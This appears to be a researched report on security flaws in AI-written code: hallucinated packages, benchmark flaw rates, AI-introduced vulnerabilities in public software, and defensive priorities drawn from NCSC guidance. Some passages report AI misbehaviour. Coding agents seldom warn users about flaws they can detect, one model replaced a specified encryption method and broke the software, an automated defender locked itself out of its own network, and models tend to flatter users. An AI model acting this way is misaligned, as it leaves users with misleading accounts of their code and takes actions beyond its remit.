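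AI models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, which creates a security risk even if the rest of the code is sound. A package is ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry. An attacker can register the invented name, upload malicious code and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, giving each nearly 40,000 programming requests. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In 2024, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

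All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach the users of several companies' models. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, but at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries had removed. Checking that a package exists is only a partial defence. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models that run on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages.

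### How often it happens

By spring 2026, Veracode had tested more than 150 models on a set of 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a short description that doesn't mention security, and the function can be written safely or unsafely. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool. The tool found a flaw in about 45% of results, a share that had barely changed in two years. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a press release from July, put the share at 44%. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a flaw in 32% of its tasks.

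High flaw rates are good for Veracode's business, and the July release recommends its products. The company also uses its own tool to decide what counts as a flaw. This does not make the figures wrong, but they depend heavily on which flaws the company chose to test. The July figures in this table are from Underhill (2026), *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

| Kind of flaw | What an attacker can do | Secure results, spring 2026 | Secure results, July 2026 |
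|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption method | Read protected data | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | Read or change a database | 82% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in a program's records | 13% | 12% |

If Veracode had tested only the top two kinds, it would have reported in the spring that 84% of results were secure. With only the bottom two, the figure would have been 14%. (The four spring figures average 49%, not the headline 55%, so they presumably cover a different set of models.)

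The choice of flaws also helps explain why the average hardly moves. If models kept failing at cross-site scripting and log injection as often as they do now, perfect results on the other two flaws would raise the average only to 57%. Santos de Moura and colleagues, who tested 31 kinds of weakness, found more progress. In all seven model families they followed, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. But the rate of log injection flaws stayed close to its maximum in every family, and no family closed the gap between working code and secure code.

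Every task in Veracode's test gave the model an opportunity to make a particular security mistake. Much ordinary code, such as a function that sorts a list of names, offers no such opportunity, so the 45% figure is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure.

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that programmers had shared online. Four static analysis tools raised 959 alerts. The researchers reviewed 114 of the flagged files by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, which made up about 2% of the original 2,315.

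The two results are compatible because Veracode estimated how often models fail when a task carries a security risk, while the DevGPT study estimated how often flaws appear across all the code people ask for. Suppose 5% of requested code (an invented figure) gives a model the chance to make a serious mistake. If the model makes the mistake 45% of the time, about 2% of all the code will be flawed.

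Neither is a good estimate for current models in everyday use. The DevGPT code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 25 of the 56 vulnerabilities were in code that users had supplied. But 2% is probably too low for the collection as a whole, because the researchers reviewed only files that a tool had flagged, and usually only one from each conversation. Of the files they reviewed, 42% had a vulnerability.

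Static analysis raises false alarms and can miss most of the real flaws. In the DevGPT study, for example, the tools flagged a data-copying operation because they did not account for a size check on an earlier line. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which a widely used tool found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

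The vulnerability rate also depends on whether it is measured per snippet, per line or per program. In the DevGPT result, 2% of snippets were vulnerable, which works out to about 1.2 vulnerabilities per thousand lines because the snippets averaged only 19 lines. A program made of 50 such snippets would have a 64% chance of containing at least one vulnerable snippet, if the flaws were independent.

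### Tests that attack the code

Early studies of AI-written code found high rates of vulnerabilities. In a study published in 2022, Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete 1,689 programs in situations chosen for their security risks, and about 40% were vulnerable. The next year, Khoury and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote only 5 of 21 small programs securely on its first attempt. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article by the DevGPT researchers, argues that such tests probably exaggerated the problem, partly because the prompts often contained vulnerable code. The models tested are now obsolete, so these studies are mainly of historical interest.

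Newer academic benchmarks run the code. They first check that it does its job, then attack it. This avoids most of the guesswork in static analysis, and a program that does nothing no longer counts as secure. But an attack-based test can still miss flaws that its designers did not think of, and the results vary enormously with the task. These are all for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
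| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Complete one short function | 13% of attempts worked but were insecure |
| Wu and colleagues | Rewrite part of a real project | 64% worked but were insecure |
| Wu and colleagues, with a security reminder | The same | 41% worked but were insecure |
| Sun and colleagues, safer code nearby | Fill a gap in a real project | 9% failed to build or had the flaw |
| Sun and colleagues, less safe code nearby | The same | 58% failed to build or had the flaw |

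Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, in which the original fix had changed many lines and the project was large. This is probably one reason for the high rate they found. The agents' code was no less secure when they had more of it to write. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when it had to rebuild a large part of the project, with nearly a third of those attempts both working and secure. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the structure of the surrounding code and so recreates the old flaw, which fits the findings of Sun and colleagues.

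None of these percentages shows whether a person would have done better. Every task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues began with a vulnerability in a real project, so the original programmers would score zero. That score doesn't show that programmers are worse than models, because the researchers picked only places where someone had already made a mistake, and a model's 75% failure rate isn't evidence that people write safer code.

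Better comparisons are rare. Belozerov and colleagues say that AI-written code in their collection was about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. They base this on 31 vulnerabilities in the model's code and 25 in the users' code, but the rates are similar only if the model and the users wrote about the same amount of code. They also describe a study by Hamer, in which a scanner found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's Java code and 302 in comparable answers that people had posted on Stack Overflow. ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the comparison was with answers on a website, not with software that a professional had tested and released.

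### Programmers with and without assistants

Trials can also compare programmers with and without an AI assistant. In an early one, published in 2023, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people five short security-related tasks. Those with an assistant often wrote less secure code, and *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) adds that they were more likely to believe their code was secure. An assistant that makes people overconfident could do harm even if its code were no worse than theirs, because they might check it less carefully.

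The more recent *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found little difference in security between code written with and without Copilot. In the study, 44 professional developers worked under both conditions on tasks that required security functions, knowing that the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but no participant produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

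The tasks may have been too hard to show a difference. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that professionals who use an assistant will catch its mistakes. *From Preventive to Reactive* reached a similar view based on interviews and observations of 15 software engineers, who found that assistants left out security measures unless someone asked for them. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

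### What lowers the rate

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code raised the share of results that were both working and secure by 15 to 22 percentage points for three models, with almost no loss of working code. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share by only 1 point. The reminder helped least with flaws that depend on unstated rules, such as which data to withhold. A programmer who knows those rules can include them in the request. In the school's case, the request would say that parents may see only their own child's report.

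Patir and colleagues compared reminders with other remedies, on 119 short functions and 392 complete web applications. The figures are the share of tasks in which the code was both working and secure:

| Model and method | Short functions | Web applications |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain request | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| With a security reminder | 42.9% | 5.1% |
| With self-criticism | 37.0% | 7.4% |
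| With security training (SafeCoder) | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| With security training (PurpCodeRL) | 30.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, plain request | 60.5% | 34.2% |
| With a security reminder | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| With self-criticism | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| Working as an agent | 91.6% | 41.8% |

In self-criticism, the model reviews its code for problems and then rewrites it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on short functions, this raised the share of working code that was secure from 71% to 96%, but lowered the share of code that worked from 85% to 60%. The security figure alone overstates the benefit because it leaves out the code that didn't work. In one case, the model replaced the encryption method in the task with a safer one, and the software at the other end could no longer read the result.

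Security training had mixed results. In one case it more than doubled a very low score on web applications, and in another it made the model substantially worse at writing short functions. Both methods used a small model from an older generation, so these results are weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve by training a frontier model for security.

The largest gain came from letting the model work as an agent. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction, since the model had learned nothing new about security. Veracode's July figures are for models without an agent's tools, so they may overstate the flaw rate for the agents many programmers now use. But agents still write insecure code, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested were all working as agents.

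A second model can catch some of what the first one misses. The six models in that benchmark made different mistakes. For 44% of tasks, at least one of the six succeeded, while the best model alone succeeded on 25%. A reviewer choosing among the six versions could reach 44% only by recognising a secure one every time. In September 2025, Belozerov and colleagues had three newer models review the 56 vulnerabilities from DevGPT. Each model detected between 44 and 46 and repaired between 42 and 44. A year earlier, GPT-4o had detected 18 of 32. The newer models also gave false alarms, including several about a harmless line that wrote a fixed message to an error log.

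Agents can often find flaws in their own code when asked. Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in code they had just written that contained the expected flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. When not asked, Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in only 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a review takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. However, the researchers only asked about flawed code, so their experiment does not show how often an agent would needlessly change code that was already sound.

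## AI-written flaws in released software

A flaw in AI-written code does no harm until the code is in software that people use. Laboratory tests examine only the code a model produces. In a company, someone may later fix or discard that code, but there may also be far more code to check than before.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known figure comes from Google, which announced in April 2026 that AI was generating 75% of its new code, with engineers then approving it (Google, 2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024. Google sells AI models, so a high figure is good publicity for the company.

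EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares two surveys of AI's share of code, which measure different things. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed people who already used AI at work. On average, the 979 who answered said AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. New Relic, another software company, surveyed 200 managers and executives at larger US companies that used AI in software engineering. Two thirds of them put AI's share of weekly code output between 51% and 75%.

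Counts of public code give much lower numbers. Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes added to a project's history, and some AI tools sign the commits they help make. *LLMVul* (2026) found signs of AI in 2.2% of 321,000 commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. In projects with at least one AI-marked commit, the share of marked commits grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

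These low figures are minimums, because much AI-written code carries no mark showing that AI wrote it. A search for Claude Code's own account name found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified by combining two methods. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, left no trace in commits. The high figures come from companies and people who have taken up AI eagerly. AI's share of all new software is probably in between, but nobody has measured it.

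### How much of it people review

An engineer can approve a change after reading it carefully or by simply clicking a button. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often changes were reviewed in open-source AI research projects, counting a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. AI-marked changes were typically reviewed less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The study also followed 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in one quarter. The review rate for their changes was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

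The person who instructed the AI may still have read those changes without a formal review. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted or objected to the agent in about half of all turns. But people mostly object to problems they can see, and software looks the same on the screen whether a permission check is working or missing.

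In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. The researchers call this "vibe coding", a term that originally meant telling an AI what you want in ordinary language and mostly not reading the code it writes. The share of sessions that were vibe coded rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Sometimes AI writes too much code for people to read. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes an Anthropic project to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks, to read them.

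### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, which tries to count the AI-written flaws that reach public vulnerability databases. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the software finds the commit that fixed a flaw, then searches the project's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, the software uses a language model to examine the history and judge whether the commit caused the flaw.

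Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had confirmed 74 cases of AI-written flaws among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 were critical and 25 high risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly figures of 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, so the March count seems to cover only about three weeks. The radar's later total, for the period to 24 March, is 78. That period ended before Project Glasswing and most of the year's surge in AI-discovered flaws.

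The radar had scanned 46,831 advisories by then, but only 24% of them, about 11,200, came with a fix it could trace. Even among these, it misses any AI-written flaw in an unsigned commit. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but for these reasons that figure is not the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio.

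Zhao estimates that the true number in open-source software is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their chat services. It has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers removed most of the AI signatures, so the radar can confirm only about 20 cases. If AI wrote all the flaws in OpenClaw, the radar missed about 14 in every 15. But people may have written some of them, and few projects are like OpenClaw, so the estimate is an informed guess.

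Claude Code appears most often in the radar's results, mostly, Zhao says, because it always leaves a signature. The suggestions GitHub Copilot makes as someone types leave no trace. Suppose two tools each cause 100 public flaws, but one signs all its commits and the other signs 5%. The radar would find 100 flaws from the first tool and 5 from the second. Choosing a tool by this count would penalize the more transparent one, and a company could make its tool look safer by removing the signature.

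The sharp rise in early 2026 is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more AI-written code, more signatures, or more people searching AI-written projects for flaws. Georgia Tech is working on ways to recognise AI code without signatures. The length of commit messages could help. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that a typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for human commits in the same projects. But a developer who wants to hide the use of AI can easily ask for shorter messages.

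### AI-written and human code in the same kinds of project

The radar has no comparison with human code. Baumann and colleagues made one by running a static analysis tool, Semgrep, on projects before and after each commit. The first two columns of figures are the study's, per 1,000 added lines, and the third is the difference between them:

| Who wrote the code | Flaws introduced | Flaws fixed | Net increase |
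|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and an agent | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Almost entirely an agent | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Code that people and agents wrote together did about as well as human code, but code that agents wrote almost alone introduced nearly four times as many flaws per line. The developers were not randomly assigned to these groups, so vibe coders may have been less experienced or building the kind of web application in which Semgrep finds the most flaws.

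The human rate may also be misleadingly low. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so human-only commits must contain the great majority of the added lines even though they come from a quarter of the sessions. Some of these commits may be bulk additions, such as copied files, which add many lines but few new flaws. Static analysis also misses many flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested six industry tools on AI-written programs with flaws that the researchers had mathematically proved to be exploitable, and the tools together missed 97.8% of them.

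Khosravani and Mockus found the opposite for bugs in general. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to the same file came from Claude Code a third as often as its share of commits would predict. Developers also undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) likewise found no broad decline in code quality after open-source projects adopted AI.

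Both findings could be right, because people discover ordinary bugs and security flaws in different ways. Users complain when a program crashes, and somebody fixes the bug. But a parent who can open their child's school report has no reason to suspect that strangers can open it too. This explanation would fit the laboratory tests, in which models often wrote code that worked but was insecure.

Vendors report worse results for AI. IBM, which sells security products, cites a December 2025 study in which AI-assisted changes had 1.7 times as many issues as human ones and 2.74 times as many security issues. *VibeGuard* (2026) attributes the 1.7 figure to CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review.

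### Leaked passwords and keys

Programs often need a password or digital key to use a database or an online service. The quickest way to make a program work is to write the key directly into the code, but then anyone who can read the code can use the key. If the code is public, attackers can copy the key without having to find a vulnerability.

In a 2026 report cited by IBM, GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code exposed secrets such as keys more than twice as often as human-only commits. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but counting keys in public code leaves less room for interpretation than rating the severity of a flaw.

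The comparison is per commit, and AI commits tend to be bigger. In a small sample by Khosravani and Mockus, the median commit by the agent OpenHands added 52 lines, while the median human commit added 28. If Claude Code's commits are larger by a similar factor, their size could explain most of the difference, and AI may leak secrets about as often per line as people do. The number of exposed keys would still grow with the amount of code.

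### Products built mostly by AI

AI wrote almost all of Anthropic's Claude Code, according to public descriptions cited in *VibeGuard*. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher noticed that a released version included a file containing the program's full original source code, about 512,000 lines from roughly 1,900 files. Competitors and attackers could therefore study the code. The direct cause was a mistake in the settings that determine which files go into the release, and a known bug in another tool made the problem worse.

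It is unclear whether AI made that mistake, and people have made similar ones for decades, so the incident is better evidence about how software is checked before release than about AI models. A reviewer could have read all 512,000 lines of code without noticing the problem, because it was in the packaging.

OpenClaw's flaws are closer to the kind that models make in tests. Two of the advisories that Georgia Tech SSLab lists concern the check on who may give the agent instructions through a chat service. In one, the code relied on a display name, which senders can change, so a stranger could pass as an approved user. In the other, leaving the list of approved users empty let in people whom the setting should have kept out. These people could make the agent act on its owner's behalf. The advisories do not report that anyone did so.

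### More code, more flaws

Users are exposed to the total number of flaws, not the number per line. A simple way to estimate it is:

flaws released = amount of code × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws that review misses.

Suppose a company writes 100,000 lines of code a year with one flaw per thousand lines, and its reviewers miss 20% of the flaws, so it releases 20 flaws a year. With AI, it writes 400,000 lines a year, and its reviewers, who have more to read, miss 40%. Even if the AI's flaw rate is the same as the staff's, the company releases 160 flaws a year, eight times as many as before.

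The rise from 20% to 40% may be optimistic. If reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in the code they read, they would have to read three quarters of all the code to miss only 40% overall. That is 300,000 lines, three times as much as before. If they had time to read only the original 100,000, they would miss 80% of the flaws and the company would release 320.

AI may not quadruple the amount of code. *From Conversation to Contribution* found that activity in open-source projects rose briefly after they adopted AI and then declined. Developers also discard a lot of AI-written code. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits. Some of the code developers keep goes into small personal tools that attackers will never see. The calculation is most relevant to companies that put most of the code they write into products.

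### The same mistake in many products

Programmers who write their own login pages make different mistakes, but if they all use the same AI model, many of the pages may have the same flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw in one AI-written project can then search thousands of others for it, as Zhao points out in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*.

Suppose 1,000 small online shops each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw (an invented figure). If the flaws are independent, about ten shops are vulnerable, probably in different ways, and an attacker has to find each flaw separately. If all the shops got the same code from the same model, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average number of vulnerable shops is ten either way, but in the bad case a single exploit works against every shop. Shared flaws also weaken the protection that little-used software gets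 from obscurity, since an attacker can treat many small programs as one large target.

Using a variety of models gives limited protection, because their code often contains the same kinds of flaw. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for office automation scripts. Of the 17 kinds of flaw in the results, nine appeared in code from all three models and 14 in code from at least two. However, the same exploit may not work on two scripts with the same kind of flaw, and the study relied on another model, Claude Code, to identify the flaws. The closest thing to an identical mistake comes from Churilov's study, in which all the models invented some of the same non-existent package names.

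Programs have long shared flaws through common libraries, but a library's maintainer can issue one fix for everybody. When a model writes a similar faulty function into a thousand programs, each has its own copy, and nobody has a list of them. But defenders can search for the faulty pattern as easily as attackers can, and the model's developer can train the next model to avoid it.

### Whether AI will make software safer

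Human programmers write many flaws too, and models may well do better. A model can review every change without getting tired, and models are much better at recognising flaws than at avoiding them. In *Broken by Default*, 55.8% of the programs that models wrote were vulnerable, but when asked to review their own code, the models identified 70 of 89 proven flaws (78.7%).

If each vulnerable program had one flaw, and a model correctly repaired every flaw it recognised, about 12% of the programs would still be vulnerable. If half of its repairs failed, as in the study that Hoodlet co-wrote, the figure would be about 34%. Either would be a large improvement, but the second would leave a third of the programs vulnerable after their owners had been told the problems were fixed.

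*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on 675 security-related changes proposed by AI and found that 15.4% introduced at least one new issue. The most common was a text search that an attacker could use to overload a program, which is usually less serious than a flaw that gives an attacker access. So many of these changes may still have made the software safer overall, but the count of new issues doesn't show whether they did.

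AI could also make it practical to move old programs into languages that rule out common memory errors. Google reports that engineers working with agents completed a complex code migration, though not necessarily to a safer language, six times faster than they could have a year earlier. The security benefit would vary; by Stenberg's count, a safer language would have prevented only about one in six of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026. It would not prevent a missing permission check, and a rewrite can drop a precaution whose purpose nobody wrote down.

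These methods will make software safer overall only if they reduce flaws per line faster than the amount of code grows. A company that writes four times as much code must cut the number of flaws it releases per line by more than three quarters to release fewer flaws than before. Mozilla, with expert staff and a model checking each change, could plausibly do that. Someone who builds an application over a weekend and never reads the code probably won't, unless the AI tool reviews and repairs its own work without being asked. Over the next few years, major programs such as browsers will most likely become safer while the number of insecure small applications grows.

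## How defensive priorities differ between AI-assisted attacks and AI-written flaws

An organisation that has never written code can still suffer an AI-assisted attack, and it has to defend its systems whether people or models wrote the software on them. The best time to stop an AI-written flaw is earlier, when someone is writing the software or deciding whether to buy it. Different people mostly do these two jobs, though in a small company the same few engineers may do both.

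### Protecting systems that are already running

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told technical teams to deal first with systems connected to the internet, then legacy systems (old technology that is hard to maintain), then everything else. According to KBY Technologies, the agency acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

Internet-facing systems come first because an AI agent can try all of them, including forgotten test servers, for very little extra money. Disconnecting a system from the internet removes that opportunity, whatever flaws the system has. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 3% chance each year of getting into any one exposed system. If the risks are independent, an organisation with 40 such systems has a 70% chance of at least one break-in a year, while one with 10 has a 26% chance.

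The NCSC suggests moving many of the remaining systems behind a corporate VPN or a sign-in service, so that strangers cannot reach them directly. A single entry point is easier to watch than many, but it makes any flaw in the VPN very serious. For systems that stay exposed, the agency wants organisations to check that they know the systems are there, maintain them fast enough, would notice suspicious activity on them, and could isolate and recover them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* puts an inventory first, because organisations cannot patch systems they do not know they have.

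For these exposed systems, the NCSC asks for patching "within hours (rather than days)". This is much stricter than Cyber Essentials, the existing British government-backed certificate in basic security, which gives organisations 14 days. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) describe that limit as a hard requirement. If an exploit appears a day after the fix, an organisation that uses all 14 days keeps its certificate but is exposed for 13 days.

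Patching that fast leaves less time for testing, but the NCSC's request concerns internet-facing systems, so organisations can take longer to test updates for machines that attackers cannot reach directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency recommends automatic updates where possible. Otherwise, organisations should rank flaws by risk, based on factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and what a successful attack would disrupt.

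Patching cannot help a machine whose maker has stopped issuing fixes. The NCSC advises owners who cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system to plan to replace or remove it, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. The machine should therefore hold no passwords that work elsewhere and connect to as few other systems as possible.

Stronger sign-in stops attackers who have a password and so do not need a software flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen login details to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code). The NCSC prefers passkeys, with multi-factor authentication as the fallback. A passkey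 is a secret key stored on a person's phone or computer. It works only with the genuine site, so there is no password to type into a fake one. A code is weaker protection because a scammer can talk someone into reading it out.

Monitoring matters because some attackers will get in anyway. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far are noisy, but some reached privileged access in less than three hours. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the US agency urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. With that authorisation, a night-shift technician can disconnect a server without first finding a director to approve it. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, likewise wanted every organisation to have fewer exposed systems and to have detection and response ready.

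Tested backups and a rehearsed response limit the damage when other measures fail. An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete or take two weeks to restore. Backups do not protect against data theft.

There is good evidence that these basics keep attackers out, since the NCSC believes they would have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen. The Zero Energy test suggested that they may do less against the newest models once those are inside a network. An organisation that has done the basics should therefore probably spend on monitoring next.

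### Why attackers can use AI more freely

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, even though AI agents that defend at any hour would be a natural response to agents that can attack at any hour. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

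An attacker's agent usually gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not, and automated systems are good at tasks with clear feedback. A defender often cannot tell whether an action worked. If nobody breaks in during the month after a new firewall rule is added, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses very little when an attack fails, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. An attacker whose agent fails against 98 of 100 organisations still gets into two. A defender's agent that takes 1,000 actions a month and is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes a month, any of which could cut off customers or staff.

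Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. Martin reports that Chismon expects some boards to see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a careless defender, except that the defender is the only one they can reprimand.

Chismon's post gives defenders five factors for judging what to automate with AI: an action's reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is, and whether staff can reverse the action. An agent that quarantines one suspicious email affects one person, who can get the email back, but one that rewrites a company's firewall rules could cut off every office, including the staff who would have to undo the change. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

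The contrast between attack and defence is less sharp than this suggests. Attackers also get misleading signals, which is why the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 had to check its results. And some defensive work has a clear measure of success, as when Mozilla's models confirmed a suspected flaw by crashing the browser.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, names three ways for defenders to use AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Chismon's objection applies mostly to automated response. Engineers can test hardening on a copy of a system, and a false lead in an investigation wastes an analyst's time but doesn't disconnect anyone. Most of the uses GAO describes are of these safer kinds, such as analysing network traffic and looking for vulnerabilities in source code.

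CISA's idea of advance authorisation also partly solves the accountability problem. A board could allow software to disconnect any office laptop that behaves suspiciously, and accept responsibility for occasional mistakes. If wrong disconnections cost £4,000 a year and the policy prevents a £500,000 intrusion once every five years, it saves far more than it costs. The board might decide differently for a machine in an operating theatre, where a wrong disconnection could harm a patient.

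Other writers have been less sure that AI favours attackers. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run the NCSC, argued in the University of Oxford's *Does digital security equilibrium hold under AI* (2025) that defenders would not necessarily lose, because both sides can use the same tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict and concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. Both date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers the attacks and models of 2026.

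There is little direct evidence on automated defence. In simulations by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders made attacks much less successful, but one locked itself out of the network it was protecting. Chismon worries about this kind of mistake. Simulations also leave out complaints from customers affected by such mistakes.

The UK is nevertheless planning to rely on such agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes an NCSC project to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. The plan is consistent with Chismon's view that autonomous defence is possible but needs research, and in September the NCSC was still preparing its research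 agenda on how to do it safely.

Chismon is probably right that organisations should not wait for autonomous defence, but AI can still help them in the meantime. *Securing the age of AI*, an interview published by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, reports that GCHQ's biggest emerging worry is a divide between organisations that can use AI defensively and those that cannot. The RUSI commentary similarly predicts that AI tools will become part of the minimum standard of defence, because human experts cannot simply do the same work without them.

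### Catching AI-written flaws before release

A company that writes software can prevent some attacks on its customers by finding flaws before releasing the software. It can also use AI more freely for this, because a false alarm about unreleased code doesn't disconnect any users.

AI often produces more code than people can read, so reviewers have to choose what to check. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises. A prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less attention than code that signs people in, handles personal information or supports critical infrastructure.

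Suppose a company's AI tools write 10,000 lines a week, and its reviewers can read 2,000 of them and catch 80% of the serious flaws in what they read. If they pick lines at random, they catch 16% of all serious flaws. If they pick the riskiest 2,000 lines, and those contain 80% of the serious flaws, they catch 64%.

The Canadian agency warns that models tend to agree with the user, and recommends neutral questions that do not suggest a preferred answer. A reviewer who asks a model for help would do better to ask "Who can open this report?" than "This is secure, isn't it?"

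Automatic tests can run on every change, however much code there is, but they have to include actions that should fail. In the earlier example of the school website, a useful test would sign in as one parent, request another family's report and check that the site refuses. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists six measures that Chismon proposed in March 2026 for AI-written code, including AI review of all code, whoever wrote it, and AI-produced tests and fuzzing for every piece of software.

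Chismon also wants "deterministic guardrails", which are fixed rules that limit what a program can do even if an attacker takes it over. For example, the hosting platform can keep a list of the internet addresses that an application may contact. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the application has fewer places to send stolen data. Such controls are valuable for AI-written code because they work even if reviewers missed the flaw.

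The simplest control is to tell the model to write secure code, which helped in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but not enough to rely on. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, 2026) recommends giving non-programmers templates that are already secure, along with a file of security instructions for the AI. If the template includes a working sign-in page, for example, the model does not have to write one.

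Packages and access keys need their own checks. A company can let its tools install packages only from an approved list, which stops a model from bringing in a malicious package published under a name the model invented. ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* recommends keeping packages up to date and never leaving keys in a public repository or in code that runs in the visitor's browser. Software can search each change for keys before the change leaves the programmer's computer. If a key becomes public, the company has to cancel it, because deleting it from the code does not delete other people's copies.

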